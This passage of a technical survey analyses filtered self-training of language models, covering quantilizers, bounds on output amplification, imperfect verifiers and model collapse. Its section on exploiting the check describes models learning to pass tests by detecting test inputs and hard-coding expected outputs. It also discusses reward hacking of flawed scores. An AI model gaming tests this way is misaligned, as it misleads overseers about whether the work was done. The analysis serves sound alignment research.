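Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. When they asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits, while its base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. They also asked Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who always chose the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random choice, but 97% to 99.9% against the models.

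Changing the sampling temperature can't correct a model that favors the wrong option, because temperature never changes which option is most likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and no positive temperature would bring that below 50%. On 100 distributions from families the model had not trained on, choosing the best temperature for each removed only 19% of the error.

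Arabi and colleagues then trained the model with a version of GRPO that scores each sampled outcome by

2 · (target probability − share of the other samples with the same outcome).

An outcome that should appear 70% of the time but makes up 90% of the other samples gets a score of −0.4, whereas a majority vote would give it the full reward of 1. This training reduced the coin's probability of heads to 4.1% and removed 36% of the error on the unfamiliar families, with almost no loss of general ability. Training with log-loss on the target probabilities removed slightly less of that error and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 58.4% to 48.2%.

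## Errors in the filter and the limits on extreme outputs

A filter only approximates what its designers want, and stronger selection makes its errors matter more. The best-known warning about this concerns systems that maximize a score directly. According to *edge instantiation*, an article on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, the highest-scoring outcome for most goals people might write down is a strange extreme. For example, a machine that maximizes the number of smiling faces might fill space with microscopic ones, because more of them would fit.

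A pass-or-fail goal doesn't remove the problem for a maximizer. In the article's example, a machine's only goal is to have a cauldron full of water. Once the cauldron is 99.9% likely to be full, the machine can still raise that probability to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling it.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more limited kind of optimizer, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picking at random from the top share q, ranked by expected score. Taylor proved that picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm on average as following the base distribution. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating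 Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this limit as a lemma.

### How much likelier an output can become

An exact pass-or-fail filter has the same limit, because it has its full effect in the first round. If a share q of the base model's outputs pass, then for every output y and any number of rounds t,

p_t(y) ≤ p_0(y)/q.

If one output in a million is dangerous and 10% of outputs pass the filter, at most one output in 100,000 is dangerous after any number of rounds. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it is weakest on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, an output that passes can become a thousand times more likely.

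Choosing among K candidates has no such permanent limit. An output can win only if it is one of the candidates, so each round can multiply its probability by up to K, and the factors compound:

p_t(y) ≤ K^t · p_0(y).

With four candidates and ten rounds, the factor is 4^10, or about a million. The table shows how the probability of an output that starts at 10⁻⁹ changes under three kinds of filter. In the second case, people choose among four candidates with the soft selection rule, and the output scores one point higher than all the others. In the third, the filter always keeps the best of four, and the output has the highest score of all.

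| Rounds | Passes a filter with q = 10% | One point ahead, soft choice among four | Top score, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 |

A filter that keeps the top 10% of outputs in every round also compounds, because the standard rises as the model improves. Ten rounds can multiply an output's probability by up to 10^10. This procedure closely resembles the cross-entropy method, an optimization algorithm that repeatedly refits a distribution to its top-scoring samples. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that when scores are noisy, the algorithm doesn't maximize the average score. Suppose half of a model's outputs always score 1, and the other half score 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second group has half the average score of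 the first, but it supplies all of the top 5%.

Small differences in the chance of passing also affect imitation far less than they affect a maximizer. If one plan for filling the cauldron works 99.9% of the time and a more extreme one works 99.99% of the time, a maximizer always picks the more extreme plan. If a pass-or-fail filter tests each plan once per round, imitation raises the odds of the extreme plan by only 0.09% per round, so doubling them takes about 770 rounds.

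### Where the limits stop holding

These limits assume unlimited samples and an exact fit. With finite samples, they hold only on average over many runs. Suppose a round draws 40,000 outputs and trains a probability table on the 10,000 that win. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ appears in only about one run in 25,000. But if it appears and wins, its probability rises 100,000-fold in a single round, to one in 10,000.

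Generalization can cause a model to exceed the limits even on average. The biased coin from the discussion of likelihood filters had one parameter for all 100 flips, and the filter kept the most probable of 50 sequences. If each sequence had instead had its own entry in a table, five rounds could have multiplied a sequence's probability by at most 50^5, or about 300 million. Because the flips shared a parameter, the probability of all heads rose by a factor of more than 10^21. A neural network also shares weights between outputs, so the limits describe how selection changes the training data better than they describe what the network learns from that data.

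The factors also multiply when harm requires several outputs in a row. If each of six steps can become ten times more likely, the whole sequence can become a million times more likely. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizers also depend heavily on the base distribution. If the base model already does something harmful 10% of the time, a tenfold limit allows that to rise to 100%.

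The guarantee on harm holds only if hidden effects are mostly harmful. Suppose half of the actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100, so the average hidden effect is 0. A filter that happens to keep only the harmful half at most doubles any action's probability, but it lowers the average to −100. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

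### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose half of a model's outputs are wrong, and a pass-or-fail filter accepts every right output and a tenth of the wrong ones. After one round, 9.1% of the outputs are wrong. If the filter's errors are systematic, so that it always accepts the same wrong outputs, everything the new model produces will pass and the share will stay at 9.1% in later rounds. If the filter makes fresh random errors each time, every round cuts the odds of a wrong output tenfold, and the share falls to 1.0% after two rounds and 0.1% after three.

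Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how many errors a single round can tolerate. In their theory, each question has two possible labels, and the generator gives the wrong one with probability p. A verifier accepts right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means

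p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted labels is always right below this threshold and always wrong above it. A verifier that accepts every right label and a tenth of the wrong ones can therefore work with a generator that is wrong up to 91% of the time. This works only because the classifier learns one general rule, so scattered errors cancel. A language model that learns the whole distribution of answers would reproduce the errors as often as they appear in the accepted data.

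Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of matrices. They trained new models on up to 10 million of its predictions. Without a verifier, the new models did worse than the original, which had learned from only 200,000 true examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. When the researchers let through a growing share of wrong predictions, new models still beat the original as long as the threshold was above about 0.65, the point at which roughly half of the wrong predictions were accepted.

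The paper describes 0.65 as close to the original model's error rate, but that rate was about 80% for greedy decoding, so the match with theory is rough. The models tolerated more errors than the formula predicts, possibly because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and don't combine into a single competing answer.

A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and kept those to which either Llama-2 itself or another model assigned the highest probability. Selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection. Selection by Llama-2 produced a model better than the original, probably because it favoured articles that were easy to summarize. The selection also drew on articles outside the original training set, so the improvement doesn't show that Llama-2 could pick out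 better summaries of the same article.

### Imperfect verifiers over many rounds

Early improvement can reverse when the rounds continue. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their verifier accepts a generated value if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. They prove that the model converges to the verifier's weights if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point.

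For example, suppose the true value is 0.5, but the verifier is centred on 0 and accepts anything between −2 and 2. The model starts by generating values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In each round, its mean moves to the average of the accepted values.

| Rounds | Model's average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
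| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The result that a pass-or-fail filter has its full effect in one round holds for a model that can fit the accepted data exactly. The model here can't, because it always generates a full bell curve. Each new version therefore produces more values that the filter rejects, mostly on the side farther from the verifier's centre. A pass-or-fail filter could also keep moving a language model's distribution round after round if the model can't learn exactly where the filter's boundary lies.

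Yi and colleagues saw the predicted convergence in a 60-round simulation. They also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then ran 40 rounds in which a second network, the verifier, picked out the most realistic 10% of its images of each digit. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the best model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on those images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined.

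In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model SmolLM2-135M to summarize news, then trained it for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its word-overlap score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while the score of a model trained on its own summaries without the filter stayed near its starting value. Because the filter and the test used the same measure, the result doesn't show whether the summaries improved in other ways.

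*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance rose and then declined when a reward model filtered the data and every round used the same amount. Increasing the amount each round made the improvement smoother, though very extensive fine-tuning still caused some decline. More data reduces random error but can't correct a reward model's bias. Selection can even speed up collapse when the selected data are biased, according to Qiao and colleagues (2026), as cited by Sumit and colleagues.

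Theoretical work has also begun to relate a verifier's strictness to the model's accuracy. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) compares the verifier's threshold with the initial model's typical error, which is about √(d/n) for d features and n training examples. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, that is 0.1 in the paper's units. A threshold much wider than that would seldom reject a value because of the model's error, so the verifier would add little information.

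### Scores that overrate some outputs

A graded score can make rare errors dominate a model's outputs. Suppose 30% of the outputs are good and score 1, while nearly all the rest are bad and score 0. One output in a million is worthless but scores 3 because of a scoring flaw. Soft selection with unlimited candidates then has the following effect.

| Rounds | Good outputs | Overrated outputs | Average score |
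|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.01% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | 1.70 |
| 8 | 3% | 97% | 2.93 |

For the first four rounds, selection mostly improves the model. The score keeps rising after that, so a developer who watches only the score would see no sign of trouble. With four candidates per choice, the overrated outputs could grow at most fourfold per round, so they would need at least ten rounds to become the majority. A pass-or-fail filter that accepts every score of 1 or more would keep them at about one output in 300,000.

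Selection can amplify a bias in an otherwise accurate scorer. In experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, selecting images by a classifier's confidence skewed the image classes, even though the classifier labelled 92% of test images correctly.

The end point also depends on whether the score comes from outside the model. An external graded score leads to the outputs it ranks highest, including those it overrates. A likelihood score leads to the base model's most probable output, and a majority vote leads to its most common answer. Feng and colleagues compared an external score with the model's own in a single selection from 50 candidate predictions of each matrix's eigenvalues. Choosing the candidate closest to the true eigenvalues gave 60.4% accuracy, while choosing the one the model considered most probable gave 19.2%, slightly worse than greedy decoding at 20.2%. The external score could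 pick out good answers that the model rarely ranked first, but a flawed external score could also pick out bad ones.

Self-reward can produce extreme outputs too, such as very short answers, repetition and sequences that the base model would almost never sample. These come from the model's own probabilities, whereas an external score can also favour an output because of something those probabilities don't reflect, such as a bug in the test program.

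### Learning to exploit the check

A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for example by checking for the test inputs and returning the expected results. Filtered fine-tuning can teach a model to write such programs even though it only trains the model to imitate accepted programs.

Suppose a model tries the trick in 0.1% of its attempts, and the trick always passes. The model also finds a real solution in 50% of attempts on the easy half of the problems and in 0.1% on the hard half. The trick then makes up 0.2% of the accepted programs for an easy problem and half of those for a hard one. If the loop keeps every accepted program, most of the training data comes from easy problems, and the trick makes up about 0.4% of it. If the loop samples enough to solve every problem and gives each problem equal weight, the trick's share rises to 25%.

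Equal weighting helps preserve coverage and calibration, but here it also gives the trick far more weight. If the model can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones, it will learn to use the trick a quarter of the time on both. On easy problems, that is a 250-fold increase, whereas exact selection on those problems alone could at most have about doubled the trick's use. The next round's filter can't reverse this increase because the trick still passes.

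The STaR experiments showed a simpler version of this problem. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures, the written steps for addition problems eventually became meaningless, even though every solution in the training data had the right final answer. The filter couldn't reject bad steps that led to a correct answer. Hidden tests, as in Strozzi's program-writing task, make a trick less likely to pass, but they don't protect against errors they share with the visible tests.

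Formal checks can also miss part of the task, as they did in the *AUXSPEC* experiments, although those errors came from models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Imitation compared with direct maximization

Carey compared filtered imitation, in which agents imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, with reinforcement learning, in which they learned to maximize the score. The comparison used three tasks whose scores were deliberately flawed. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being farther to the right. In another, a robot had to hop forward but earned points for leaning. In the third, a pinball game, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

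In all three tasks, the maximizers scored high but performed badly at the real task, and the filtered imitators did better. But filtering clearly improved on plain imitation only for the hopping robot, and only when the agent copied the top 1% of attempts. In the other two tasks, filtering made performance somewhat worse. The pinball data contained only 380 games, so the top 1% was about four games. The results support the idea that one filtered round limits exploitation, but the experiments used a single round of human data, so they don't test repeated self-training.

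The argument that log-loss limits extreme outputs starts from the unfiltered case, where training on the model's own samples gives an expected gradient of zero. Any systematic change must therefore come from the filter or from the details of sampling and training. Ferbach and colleagues add that choosing among only a few candidates acts as a regularizer. By contrast, a method that maximizes the score directly can move to the highest-scoring output, however rare it was at the start.

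*when to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a system that alternates between imitation and optimization can lose this protection and settle on one fixed action, with no limit on the hidden loss. This objection is correct for graded selection. Each round may be mild, but it starts from the previous round's result, so repeated rounds approach the highest-scoring outputs within the base model's reach. The objection is much weaker against a fixed pass-or-fail standard, where the limit of 1/q holds over repeated rounds as long as the model fits the filtered data closely.

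The practical difference depends on how many rounds developers run and how selective each round is. Soft selection would need a thousand rounds to match the KL penalty weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used in reinforcement learning. Best-of-four selection reaches a similar weight in five rounds, though that weight applies to ranks instead of raw scores.
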